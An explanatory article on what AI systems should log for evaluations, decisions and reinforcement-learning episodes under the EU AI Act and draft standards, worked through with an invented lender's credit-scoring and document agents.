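# Logging requirements for AI systems: what to record about evaluations, decisions and reinforcement-learning episodes, and for how long

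## What AI systems log, and why

A log is a set of records, in time order, that a computer system writes automatically as it runs. NIST, the US standards agency, defines a log as "a record of the events occurring within an organization's systems and networks". An event is anything that happens in or to a system and is worth recording, such as a decision, an error or a person overruling the machine.

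Operators of AI systems have an extra reason to keep logs. An engineer who has the code and input of an ordinary program can usually work out what it did, but this often fails with a language model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists some of the reasons: the model picks its words partly at random, the documents it searches change, and the company that hosts it may update it or send a request to a different model without telling anyone. If nobody recorded what happened at the time, it may be impossible to recover. Article 12 of the EU AI Act also makes logging a legal duty, which *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the Act, explains for developers of high-risk systems.

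ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard for AI logging, opens by stating that developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running". It adds that logging costs money and can slow a system down, which are reasons not to record everything.

### An invented lender

As an example, an invented lender uses three AI systems for most of its work on personal loans and credit cards. The first is an agent, a system that chooses actions in sequence; today that is often a language model that calls software tools. It reads each application, requests missing payslips and extracts their figures. The second, a scoring model, estimates whether the applicant will repay, and approves or declines the application. The third sets credit limits each month for existing cardholders, using a rule it learned from past accounts.

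Crosman (2026), in *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions*, reported that the bank TD's first AI agent already gathers missing documents and verifies data for mortgage applications. Automatic credit limits have a longer history. *Calculating optimal limits for transacting credit card customers* (2015) cites work from 2003 that treated limits and interest rates as a sequence of decisions aimed at maximising the customer's lifetime value to the lender.

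On 9 December 2025 the scoring model declines application 20817. Eleven months later, the applicant complains, suspecting that the lender got the income wrong, and asks why the application was refused. By now the lender runs a newer scoring model, and the supplier has updated the agent's language model. The lender's answer depends on what its systems recorded that day and how much of that record still exists.

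### What the records look like

A log entry, in ISO/IEC's description, can hold a timestamp, the name of the component that produced it, a code for the type of event, the content itself and a mark of severity. Here is a piece of the lender's log from that afternoon, with one event to a line:

```
2025-12-09 14:01:37  document-agent  file_received  payslip_2.pdf        info
2025-12-09 14:01:52  document-agent  field_missing  employer_start_date  warning
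2025-12-09 14:02:11  scoring-model   decision       application 20817    info
```

The last line shows that a decision happened and not much more. For the decision itself the lender needs a prediction record, the log entry for one model output. It holds the input or a reference to it, the output, the model version, the time, and the confidence, which is the number the model gives for how likely its answer is to be right:

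```
2025-12-09 14:02:11 | input: ref 20817-final | model: credit-score 3.2 | output: decline | confidence: 0.81
```

The lender has stored a reference to the application here instead of a copy. This saves space and keeps the personal data in one place, but the reference is only as useful as the file it points to. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, a list of shared field names from an open-source project, makes a similar choice for language models. It leaves the full text of inputs and outputs out of the record by default and includes a warning that this text probably contains personal data. It also has two fields for the model, one for the model name that the user's software requested and one for the model that responded. The second field matters more when someone is handling a complaint eleven months later.

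An evaluation record is the stored result of scoring one output on one metric, together with the scorer and its version. Suppose the lender has a second model check a sample of the agent's work each week:

```
2025-12-16 09:30:04 | output: 20655-income | metric: income_matches_payslip | score: 1 (pass) | scorer: doc-checker 1.4
```

OpenTelemetry's fields for an evaluation cover the metric, the score, a readable label, an explanation and the identity of the output, but not the scorer, which seems like a real gap. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, a language model with published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on the same benchmark because of differences in the evaluation software. The format it proposes therefore records who ran an evaluation, on which model and with what settings. It also records whether higher scores are better, since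 0.31 is a good score for toxicity but a poor one for writing code.

The system that sets credit limits needs a different vocabulary, because each of its decisions changes the situation it faces next. The terms come from reinforcement learning, a way of training systems by reward. The rule by which an agent chooses an action from what it observes is its policy. The environment is everything the agent acts on and receives observations from, in this case the customer and the account. One cycle of observation, action and result makes a step, and the reward is a number that tells the agent how good the result was: for the lender, the month's income from the account minus any losses. An episode is one run from start to end, which here means the life of one account, and a trajectory is the full ordered record of its steps. In this sample the first line describes the episode and the others begin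 its trajectory:

```
episode: account 5112 | 2024-10 to 2025-11 | steps: 14 | ended: customer closed account
step 1 | observed: balance 0, late payments 0   | action: set limit 1,000 EUR  | reward: 0.00
step 2 | observed: balance 420, late payments 0 | action: keep limit           | reward: 5.10
```

*Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente et al., 2026) describes an open-source library that stores research data in much this form. Each episode has its observations, actions and rewards, plus separate flags for a real ending, like the closed account, and for a run that hit a time limit. The library also keeps the random seed, the starting number from which a simulator can regenerate the same episode if the same policy runs again, though a lender has no such seed for its customers.

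A run of the document agent leaves a trajectory too. This is the one for application 20817:

```
step 1 | read application form               | result: income field blank
step 2 | asked applicant for payslips        | result: 2 files received
step 3 | extracted income from payslips      | result: 2,150 EUR a month
step 4 | passed application to scoring model | result: accepted for scoring
```

If the applicant is right about the income, step 3 is the obvious place to look, but its entry does not show which payslip the figure came from. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that developers log much more, including the parameters of every tool call and the reasoning trace, which is the text a language model writes while working towards an answer.

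### Records from a system and records about it

All of these entries come from systems in operation. The lender also keeps records about its systems, and *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two kinds. Records from a system describe how it actually functioned, including how people used it, what actions it took and what results its models gave. Records about a system describe how people commissioned, built, deployed and monitored it, and include design documents, risk assessments, test data and staff manuals.

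Suppose the lender's manual requires a loan officer to review every refusal with a confidence below 0.85. Application 20817 was refused at 0.81, so an officer should have reviewed it, and only the log can show whether anyone did. The log doesn't record why the lender chose 0.85, or whether its engineers ever tested the document agent on payslips from people with two jobs. That information belongs in the design file and the test report.

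Evaluation scores can fall on either side of this boundary. A score from testing before launch belongs with the records about the model, while a score on a live decision is better kept beside that decision's prediction record. Some of what happens in operation is also not logged automatically. Chappidi and colleagues distinguish passive recording, which the software does unaided, from active recording, which needs a person to supply information. If an officer overrules the scoring model, the software can record the click, but it can record the reason only if the officer types one in.

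### Three uses that ask for different logs

Monitoring performance is the most common reason for keeping records, given by 74% of the practitioners Chappidi and colleagues surveyed. The lender's engineers plot approval rates, late payments and missing fields to look for errors and for drift, a change over time in the inputs or in how the inputs relate to the right answer. Monitoring uses the same few fields from many cases, so the charts look the same if one record in a thousand goes missing at random.

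A missing record could prevent an auditor from checking whether a system followed a rule, for example that every refused applicant must receive a notice. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sharply distinguishes audit records from ordinary logs, which developers write to help them debug. An audit record is evidence for an outsider, who may read it long afterwards and with access to only part of the system, so it has to be complete, follow an agreed structure and reveal any tampering. On this account, adding a "compliance" tag to the debugging log is not enough.

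The third use is finding causes after an incident, which requires detailed records of a single case. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) includes inputs, outputs, model version and configuration in its list of what to capture, as well as any changes to safeguards and operating procedures that bear on the incident. Engineers use much of the same data for monitoring. Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that investigators, unlike engineers, must also be able to show where each record came from and who has handled it since, because their findings have to withstand a challenge in court, before a regulator or in a contract dispute.

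A log can be good for one of these purposes and nearly useless for another. In August 2025, users of the Claude language models began to complain of worse answers. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from Claude's maker, Anthropic, traces the problem to three overlapping infrastructure bugs. One bug sent requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August, affecting about 0.8% of requests to one model, and peaked at 16% during the worst hour on 31 August.

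Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the decline, and an average score may be a poor way to detect one like it. If a model normally got 90% of a test's answers right, and 0.8% of requests were misrouted and all of those failed, its score would fall to about 89.3%, which is easy to mistake for noise. The real effect on the average was probably smaller, since Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Some users had much worse results than the average, because a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again.

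Scores of this sort are a sensible way to compare two versions of a model, but engineers could not use them to identify which requests had gone wrong or what those requests had in common. For that they needed to read the conversations, and Anthropic's privacy controls limited when they could, especially if the user had not submitted the conversation as feedback. It's hard to know how much open access would have sped up the search, because one of the bugs appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were running, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

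Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar case from the spring of 2026, in which three product changes made its coding tool worse and evaluations did not at first reproduce what users were reporting. Anthropic credits users who sent in specific, reproducible examples with leading it to the faults. Evaluations helped later, when engineers removed lines from the model's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop caused by a single added instruction.

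The lender could be in the same position in November 2026, with charts for December 2025 that are in perfect order but contain nothing about one payslip. A complete file on application 20817 would also not show whether the scoring model was drifting.

People who work on these problems have quite different views about what the lender should have recorded. Legislators specify the purposes a log must serve and let developers choose which events to record. Monitoring engineers want records they can use to measure performance across many cases, and reinforcement-learning researchers want every step of every episode. Incident investigators want enough detail to reconstruct a single decision. Data-protection advocates want the lender to record less and delete it sooner. The disagreement comes down to three questions: whether a fuller log shows why a system decided as it did, how long a log stays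 useful, and who should hold, read and be able to change it.

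## The legislators' view: name the purposes and let providers choose the events

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, attaches its strictest duties to high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include recruitment, education and border control. Point 5(b) adds judging whether a person is creditworthy, so the lender's scoring model falls under these rules. Most of the duties bind the provider, which develops the system, and some bind the deployer, which uses it. A lender that builds its own scoring model has both sets of duties.

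### Article 12, clause by clause

Article 12 contains the logging duty. Its first paragraph, as worded on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. This is a design rule, which a provider satisfies by building a system that can write its own logs throughout that period. Articles 19 and 26(6) cover keeping those logs and set a minimum retention period of six months.

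Paragraph 2 gives the purposes. The logs have to make the system's functioning traceable, to a degree that suits its intended purpose, and must therefore be able to capture events relevant to:

- situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- the provider's monitoring of the system after it goes on the market, under Article 72
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation, under Article 26(5)

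Some of these terms have specific legal meanings. An AI system "presents a risk" under Article 79(1) when it could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights more than is reasonable and acceptable for its purpose. For the lender, that could mean refusing applicants from one ethnic group more often than their finances explain. Beside the legal text, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* defines a substantial modification as a change after launch that the provider did not foresee when it first assessed the system against the Act, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Replacing the scoring model with one that the lender never assessed might qualify, but the replacement would show up in a log only if the log includes the model version.

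Article 72 requires the provider to collect data on performance over the system's lifetime and, where relevant, to analyse the system's interaction with other AI systems. The interaction requirement could matter for application 20817, which passed from the document agent to the scoring model. If the two count as separate systems, the lender should analyse the handover between them. If they are components of one system, Article 72 doesn't require that analysis. In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) takes the one-system reading because the Act defines an AI system in the singular and its documentation and logging rules have no term for a chain of models and tools.

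Paragraph 3 contains the only list of required content. It binds remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by comparing, say, their faces with a database. The logs of such a system must include at least:

- the start and end of each use, with date and time
- the reference database against which the system checked its input
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the results

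Credit scoring falls outside paragraph 3, so the lender faces no minimum list at all. An entry as thin as this one would go some way towards all three purposes in paragraph 2:

```
2025-12-09 14:02:11 | model: credit-score 3.2 | output: decline | input check: passed
```

Engineers could use entries like this to calculate refusal rates, notice version changes and count inputs that failed a check. But the entry does not record the application number, the applicant's income or whether a loan officer reviewed the refusal. A regulator might well object that this is not enough for a system that decides on loans. That objection would have to rest on the word "traceability", which the Act does not define.

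### Duties that apply before the logging duty

Article 12 does not bind the lender yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026, attributes the postponement partly to missing technical standards. The standards bodies missed the Commission's first deadline of April 2025 and a later one of August 2025.

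The amendment left two related duties where they were:

| Duty | Who owes it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate a serious incident (Article 73(6)) | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Explain a decision to the person affected (Article 86) | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
| Build in logging (Article 12), for Annex III uses such as credit scoring | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Build in logging (Article 12), for AI in regulated products under Annex I | Provider | 2 August 2028 |

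Under Article 73(6), a provider that has reported a serious incident must investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This preserves the system as evidence, but Mahale notes that the article does not specify any records for investigators to use. A single misread payslip is unlikely to count as a serious incident, though the wrongful refusal of a whole group of applicants might. The lender would then have to avoid such changes to its own software until it had informed the authorities, while the supplier of the agent's language model could perhaps keep updating the model.

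Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk system and they consider the decision harmful to them. The applicant behind 20817 probably can't rely on it, because the lender refused the loan almost eight months before the right took effect. Someone refused today could ask the lender what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The lender might answer that a model recommended refusal and that an income of 2,150 euros a month counted against the applicant. Mahale reads the right as covering only this much, and not how the system arrived at the figure or which payslip it came from.

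These duties begin sixteen months before the logging duty. Mahale argues that in the meantime nobody is obliged to keep the records needed for the explanation or the investigation. That is true of the AI Act, but it overstates the gap for a lender, which already keeps records under financial-services law. Article 19(2) relies on those existing rules for banks' logs. But the rules were not designed for tracing one figure through an agent and a scoring model, so the lender could comply with them and still have no answer about the payslip.

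### The two draft standards

To fill in its technical requirements, the Act relies on harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. Once a standard's reference appears in the EU's Official Journal, a system that conforms to the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers (Article 40(1)). Two draft standards deal with logging. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international one, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical foundation, and the European one, prEN 18229-1, connects it to the Act.

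ISO/IEC's draft organises logging around triggers, the circumstances in which a system should write an entry. Some triggers come from operation, including software errors, outlier inputs, possible attacks, and users' requests and their outcomes. Others come from automated monitoring, for example when software detects unwanted bias, drift or inputs from outside the system's domain. The rest come from human oversight, for example when an officer steps in.

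A provider does not have to log every such event. Under the draft, risk determines which events the system should detect, which of those are relevant, and which relevant events it should record. The provider must explain and justify its criteria in the technical documentation, along with the accuracy of its timestamps and any limits that come from storage or privacy. The lender, for example, could leave payslip references out of its log, but it would have to give a reason in writing, and an auditor could challenge that reason.

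VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, gives a fairly concrete list of what to log. It includes the usual timestamps, component names and severity levels, along with error codes and messages, what the system did next (retries, fallbacks, notifying a user, escalating to a person) and, where privacy permits, user IDs. These fields suit a system that has detected its own failure. If the document agent misread a payslip, it most likely raised no error, since it produced a plausible figure and the scoring model accepted it. The trigger that logs request outcomes might still have produced an entry. An annex provides an information model, a sample data structure that providers may adapt.

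In the European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the definition of traceability seems to matter more than any of the fields. For the purposes of Article 12, the draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs an account of how the system was functioning, sufficient for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The lender could pass this test with application 20817, because the log shows that the approved version, credit-score 3.2, was assessing a consumer's loan application, as intended. It could pass even if the income was wrong. The definition also doesn't require that the applicant be able to verify anything.

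Other parts of the draft are more demanding. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that fails to occur, so a loan officer's missing review could have its own log entry. Providers must also set the level of traceability according to the harm the system could do. If the harm is irreversible, for example, they must keep logs until someone can identify and attribute it.

Only part of each text is free to read. For 24970, the free part of the 2025 draft contains the introduction, the definitions, the general requirements and a full table of contents, but not the clauses that describe the triggers, the information to log and the sample data structure. The free part of 18229-1 ends partway through its table of traceability levels. The contents list of the German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), also includes a table titled "Summary of events to log", the page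 a provider would most like to see. DIN sells the full draft from €90.50. A person who wants to know what a lender should have recorded therefore has to pay to find out, though Mahale's description of drafts at this stage as non-public is slightly too strong. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, had asked the Commission in late November 2026 for more openness in this process.

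Neither standard was finished at the start of December 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 reached its final draft in the spring, and catalogues still listed it as one in early December. CEN's draft was open for comment from 28 May to 20 August 2026. The catalogue that lists both drafts gives planned publication dates of 30 May 2027 for 18229-1 and 14 June 2027 for the European edition of 24970. If the standards are published on those dates, providers will have about six months to read the final texts before Article 12 applies to credit scoring. So far the Official Journal has published the reference of only one harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286 on quality management, which the Commission announced on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

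### The case for leaving the list open

Article 12 covers systems as different as those that read X-rays, rank job applicants and decide who gets a loan. A list of what to log that was general enough for all of them would include little more than items like time, version and output, while a detailed list would have to be written separately for each category. BSI's *AI system logging*, an early proposal for a logging standard based on a 2022 draft of the Act, called for a single machine-readable format that providers could extend, because the risks to be logged depend on the system.

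Lists of events also go out of date. ISO/IEC's draft notes that the relevance of a logged event can shift as users' needs, operating conditions or interactions with other AI systems change. Mahale searched the Act's rules on documentation and record-keeping for the words "agent", "orchestration" and "reasoning" and found none of them. Mahale counts this as a weakness, but it is also an argument for legislating by purpose. If the drafters had written a list for credit scoring in 2021, when the Commission proposed the Act, they would probably have been thinking of a model that takes a form and returns a score. The list would have had no entry for a tool call or for a figure that a language model extracted from a payslip. The purposes in Article 12(2) apply to the document agent without amendment.

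This flexibility leaves providers to work out for themselves what the law requires. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with software developers and compliance staff at a bank to turn Articles 9 to 15 of the Act into a checklist of questions. They describe the Act's operational guidance as limited, particularly when a provider builds on somebody else's language model and can't get the technical information it needs from the supplier, as is the case with the lender's document agent.

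A more serious problem is that providers choose events by predicting what might go wrong. If the lender's engineers had foreseen that the agent might confuse two payslips, they would have logged which one it used, and they might well have fixed the fault too. The failures they didn't foresee are the most likely to be missing from the log. CEN's draft has a clause on continually reassessing which events to record, which should improve the log over time but can't restore what the lender failed to record on 9 December 2025.

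### Does the law or the standard supply the content?

The Act leaves the details of log content to standards, but the Commission's request for those standards doesn't specify them either. Mahale examined the request, M/613, which sets out what CEN and CENELEC are to write. Its two sentences on record-keeping refer back to the Act, calling for specifications that "comprehensively cover all elements referred to in Article 12".

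Mahale thinks the circle matters because the purposes in Article 12(2) all concern the system as a whole. A provider can establish whether a system presents a risk, how it performs over its lifetime and how it is running today without knowing which document, tool call or model step decided a particular case. A provider could therefore log enough for every purpose in the Act and still be unable to explain one contested decision. Mahale accepts that the Act allows providers to record more, and proposes twelve requirements for doing so, but objects that the Act doesn't oblige them to.

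Standards bodies can, however, write more than the request spells out, and there are signs that they have. ISO/IEC 24970 has a clause headed "Required information", and CEN's draft has a clause on events to log that covers hazardous situations, substantial modifications and both kinds of monitoring in turn. Mahale concedes that detailed content in these clauses would narrow the objection, but points out that no binding instrument would have required it.

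The standards will very probably give the lender more detail than Article 12 does about errors, drift and human intervention. They are less likely to require the lender to record which payslip a figure came from, because CEN's definition of traceability concerns verifying that the approved system was running within its purpose, and risk still determines which events count. Harmonised standards are also voluntary. A provider that ignores them loses the presumption of conformity but may try to show by other means that it complies. The Commission could still add detail itself, since it must publish guidance by 2 September 2027 with a template for the monitoring plan that Article 72 requires. A template that named the data to collect would in effect specify what providers should log.

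### The opposite design: a fixed list for automated cars

When observers from the Commission considered BSI's early proposal, they thought that real-time reporting might be unnecessary and that a "blackbox", from which someone retrieves data when needed, might be enough. Vehicle law already provides for a similar device, and the regulator chose which events it records.

UN Regulation 157, which dates from 2020, covers cars that can keep themselves in their lane on a motorway without the driver steering. Each car must carry a data storage system for automated driving. The regulation lists the occurrences that this recorder has to store, whoever made the car. They include switching the system on or off, a demand that the driver take over, an emergency manoeuvre, a detected collision, a severe failure, and the manoeuvre by which the car brings itself to a stop if the driver doesn't respond.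 Each entry has the type of occurrence, the reason where there is one, the date and the time to the second. An invented journey might leave this:

```
2026-03-04 08:12:40 | system activated
2026-03-04 08:31:07 | takeover demand    | reason: unplanned event
2026-03-04 08:31:12 | system deactivated | reason: driver steered
```

The recorder is mainly meant to show whether the driver or the system was in control at a given moment. If a crash happened at 08:31:10, the entries would show that the driver had been told to take over three seconds earlier and had not yet done so. Police and insurers can read the entries the same way for every make of car, and no manufacturer can omit the takeover demand by judging it unimportant in its own risk assessment. The entries give only a broad category of reason for the demand, and they include nothing the cameras recorded.

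A fixed list works well here because the feature is so similar across cars. In all of them, it switches on and off and hands control back to a person. Even so, the list soon became outdated. The 2020 version of the regulation covered cars that stayed in one lane at up to 60 km/h. A 2022 amendment allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h and automatic lane changes, which the original list did not include.

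The AI Act covers a wide range of systems, but credit scoring, like automated driving, is probably uniform enough for the law to list the events to record. Lenders use different models, but they all receive an application, run some version of a model on it and approve it, decline it or pass it to a person. The biometric list in Article 12(3) adapts quite easily to this process. Lenders would record the time of each decision, the databases checked, the input data behind each refusal and the name of any officer who reviewed it. Adding the model version makes five fields, none of which depends on how the model works.

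For application 20817, those fields would have recorded the income the scoring model received and whether an officer looked at the refusal, as the lender's manual required. The applicant could then have compared 2,150 euros with the payslips. The fields would not have shown how the document agent arrived at that number, and a regulator who tried to add a field for it would have to guess how next year's agents will read documents. A short compulsory list for each high-risk use, with the provider free to choose the rest, would avoid most of the ageing problem, because it would cover only the parts of the lending decision that stay the same from one system to the next. The Act already does this for biometric identification, and there seems to be no strong reason for credit scoring not to have its own list.

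## The monitoring view: record what measures performance across many cases

Monitoring engineers want logs that let them measure how well a system works. In their experience, an AI system usually fails gradually rather than by crashing. Its inputs drift away from the data it was trained on, and the share of wrong answers rises over weeks or months while the answers still look plausible.

A single record can't show this kind of failure. A scoring model with a 10% error rate makes mistakes even when it works as designed, so one wrong refusal isn't evidence of a fault. Suppose the error rate rises to 14%. If the lender knows the outcomes of 100 cases, chance alone typically moves the measured rate by about three percentage points, so the rise is hard to distinguish from noise. With 1,000 cases, chance moves it by about one point, and the rise is large enough to investigate.

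*ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lists technical gaps that can keep a high-risk system from meeting the AI Act's requirements. One is having no live monitoring after launch, even when the company tested the model rigorously beforehand. Sculley and colleagues (2015) and Breck and colleagues (2017) provide the engineering background in their papers on running machine learning in production. The claim that most failures are gradual is a generalisation with clear exceptions, such as the Claude routing bug of August 2025, which began on a single day.

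### A prediction record, field by field

The log entry that the lender actually has for application 20817 is one line long. The engineers would have preferred something like this:

```
time          2025-12-09 14:02:11
application   20817
input checks  missing: 1 (employer_start_date) | schema: ok | range: ok | similarity: ok
features      income 2150 | existing_debt 6200 | years_employed 4.2 (filled in)
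output        decline
confidence    0.81
threshold     officer review below 0.85
model         credit-score 3.2
outcome       none yet
```

An input quality check is an automatic test that an input is complete, in range and similar to the data the model was built for. These checks are useful because they work at once, whereas the lender may wait a year or more to learn whether a borrower repays. There are four common ones:

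| Check | What it tests | What it could catch at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Every expected field has a value | No start date for the applicant's job |
| Schema | Fields have the expected names and types | Income arrives as text instead of a number |
| Range | Each value is possible | The agent reads "2.150" on a payslip as 2.15 euros |
| Similarity | The whole input resembles the training data | A 19-year-old with 25 years in the same job |

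If the applicant earns 3,150 euros but the document agent read 2,150, all four checks would pass, because an income of 2,150 euros is not unusual.

The log should record the result of each check instead of a single "passed". The document agent reported a missing start date, but the scoring model still made its decision nineteen seconds later, presumably because the lender's software treats that field as optional. An entry reading "input check: passed" would be accurate but wouldn't show that the date was missing.

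The features are the numbers the model calculates with, after other software has filled gaps, converted units and combined columns. Suppose the lender's software replaces a missing start date with the training-data average of 4.2 years. An engineer who follows the input reference back to the application form will find only a blank where the model used 4.2. Storing the features also helps engineers find training-serving skew, in which software calculates a feature one way for training and another way in live use. If the training data contained income after tax and the live system sends income before tax, every applicant looks richer than they are. The drawback is that storing features creates a second copy of personal data, which storing only a reference avoids.

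It is easy to forget to record the threshold beside the output. The threshold is the cut-off at which a number leads to a different action, and managers can change it without touching the model. If the lender lowers its threshold for an officer's review from 0.85 to 0.80 next spring, someone who reads the old records against the new rule will conclude that 20817 never needed a review. The model version matters for the same reason. A jump in refusals could come from the applicants, the threshold or a new model, and engineers can only tell which if each record holds all the relevant fields.

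The true outcome is the last thing to be recorded, because software has to find the original record by its application number months later and add whether the borrower repaid. *Record-Keeping*, the engineering guide to the Act, similarly recommends that model logs include inputs, outputs, times, expected outputs and users' changes. For the document agent, the correct answer can come within hours, when an officer notices a wrong income and fixes it, but for the scoring model it may never come. Application 20817 didn't lead to a loan, so nobody will find out whether the applicant would have repaid. Credit analysts have known about this problem for decades, and their remedies are imperfect. A lender can approve a few random applicants whom the model would have refused, which costs money, or buy data on how refused applicants behaved with other lenders, who may have offered different terms.

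Driouich and colleagues' shorter list treats the system's ID, the time, an input reference, the output, the operator's ID and any risk flags as mandatory. They count a missing link to the system version as a separate gap. Article 12 names none of these for credit scoring, so "mandatory" is their reading of the law. The list also omits the confidence, the threshold and the outcome, so a lender could fill in every field and still be unable to tell whether its model's confidence can be trusted. Driouich and colleagues do, however, count missing calibrated uncertainty as a gap.

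### Measuring drift

To check for drift in one input, engineers compare its distribution in the training data with its distribution now. A common measure in credit scoring is the population stability index. The engineers divide the values into bins, take the share of live cases in each bin (p) and the share of training cases (q), and add up the following across the bins:

(p − q) · ln(p / q)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Each bin contributes zero if its share hasn't changed and a positive amount if it has, because the two factors always have the same sign. Suppose the lender does this for monthly income:

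| Monthly income | Training (q) | Live (p) | p − q | ln(p / q) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 3,500 euros | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.511 | 0.102 |
| 2,000 to 3,500 euros | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Under 2,000 euros | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.693 | 0.139 |
| **Index** | | | | | **0.241** |

By a widely used rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means the population is stable, 0.1 to 0.25 deserves attention and anything higher calls for action. The lender's value of 0.24 is near the top of the middle band. These cut-offs are a convention, and the index depends on how engineers choose the bins. With ten bins and 100 live applications, it averages about 0.09 even when the population has not changed. An empty bin makes the index infinite, so engineers usually merge small bins.

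The index also doesn't show why recorded incomes have fallen. Poorer people may be applying, in which case the lender is using the scoring model on customers who are less well represented in its training data. Or the applicants may be the same as before, but the document agent has started reading only one payslip from people with two jobs. To help distinguish these causes, engineers could calculate the index separately for each version of the agent, provided the log records the version.

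Small faults barely change the index. If the agent's mistake moved 2% of all applicants from the top bin to the bottom one, the shares would become 48%, 30% and 22%, and the index would be 0.003. No engineer would investigate a value that low, but at a lender with 50,000 applications a year, the mistake would affect 1,000 people.

The index misses changes in how income relates to repayment. If rents rise, an income of 2,500 euros may no longer leave enough for repayments. The index for income would still be zero, and only the outcomes would show the problem.

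### Why the raw confidence has to be stored

Engineers call a model calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Among loans that it approved with a confidence of 0.95, about 95% should end in repayment. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, include calibration and drift detection among the checks they propose for Article 15, which covers accuracy and robustness. A calibration check needs two of the fields above, the confidence and the outcome. Suppose the lender groups its approved loans by confidence a year later:

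| Confidence at approval | Loans | Repayments to expect | Loans repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.95 | 1,000 | 950 | 948 |
| About 0.85 | 400 | 340 | 300 |
| **All** | **1,400** | **1,290** | **1,248** |

The stored confidences show that the model's confidence was about right for the safest borrowers and ten percentage points too high for the others, a gap far too large to be due to chance. The lender could then correct the lower confidences or tighten the cut-off, and leave the rest of the model alone. If it had stored only the decisions, it would know that 1,248 of 1,400 borrowers (89%) repaid, which might look like a slightly disappointing year.

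Raw confidences also give an earlier warning. Suppose the scoring model approves 700 of 1,000 applicants in both October and November, but its average confidence in those approvals falls from 0.95 to 0.88. The approval rate won't change until enough applicants fall below the cut-off. Engineers can see the decline in confidence weeks before that happens, and long before anyone misses a payment.

A calibration check needs outcomes, so the lender can't run one on refused applications. It therefore can't tell whether the 0.81 on application 20817 is a good estimate. The approved loans are at best indirect evidence, because refused applicants differ from approved ones.

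### What a 1% sample would miss

Keeping only a random sample of records saves money and works well for averages. One per cent of a million decisions is 10,000 records, which is plenty for the stability index or a calibration table.

Random sampling works badly for small faults. Suppose a fault affects 50 people, perhaps because they all sent payslips from one employer that uses an unusual layout. If the lender keeps each record with a probability of 1%, the chance that it loses all 50 is 0.99^50, or about 60%. There is a 31% chance that it keeps exactly one, which would look like an ordinary mistake. An engineer would need at least two to notice a pattern, and the chance of keeping that many is about 9%.

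The usual reply is to sample only the routine cases and keep every error, override and low-confidence decision. This is better because it would keep the record of application 20817 at any cut-off above 0.81, along with any of the 50 refusals that officers had overruled. But a misread payslip may not produce any of these signals. If the scoring model had refused the applicant with a confidence of 0.93, the record would have had the same 1% chance of being kept as any routine case.

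Keeping records selectively also distorts the averages unless the log shows why the lender kept each one. Say the lender makes 10,000 decisions. It keeps all 400 that had an error, an override or low confidence, and finds 60 of them wrong. It also keeps a random 96 of the other 9,600 and finds one wrong. Dividing 61 mistakes by 496 records gives an error rate of 12%. The right calculation counts the one mistake in the random sample 100 times, because each sampled record represents 100 decisions. That gives an estimated 160 mistakes in 10,000, or 1.6%. This estimate is still uncertain, because it would have been 0.6% if the random sample had contained no mistakes.

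Driouich and colleagues count logging by sampling alone as a compliance gap, and a lender seems to have little reason to sample its prediction records anyway. The record shown earlier takes up less than 500 bytes, so a million would fit in half a gigabyte. Sampling makes more sense for bulky material, such as scanned payslips and the full text of the document agent's runs. A sensible lender would keep the short record for every decision and apply the sampling rules only to the rest.

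### What belongs in an evaluation record

Live outcomes are slow and sometimes never arrive, so engineers also test their systems on cases to which they know the answer. Suppose the lender has 200 difficult payslips and runs the document agent on all of them before each update. It could store the total, or one evaluation record for each payslip:

```
item           payslip-088
system         document-agent 2.1
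prompt         extract-income v14
settings       temperature 0 | max output 500 tokens
tool budget    10 calls
output         2150
target         3150
metric, score  income_exact, 0
scorer         doc-checker 1.4
```

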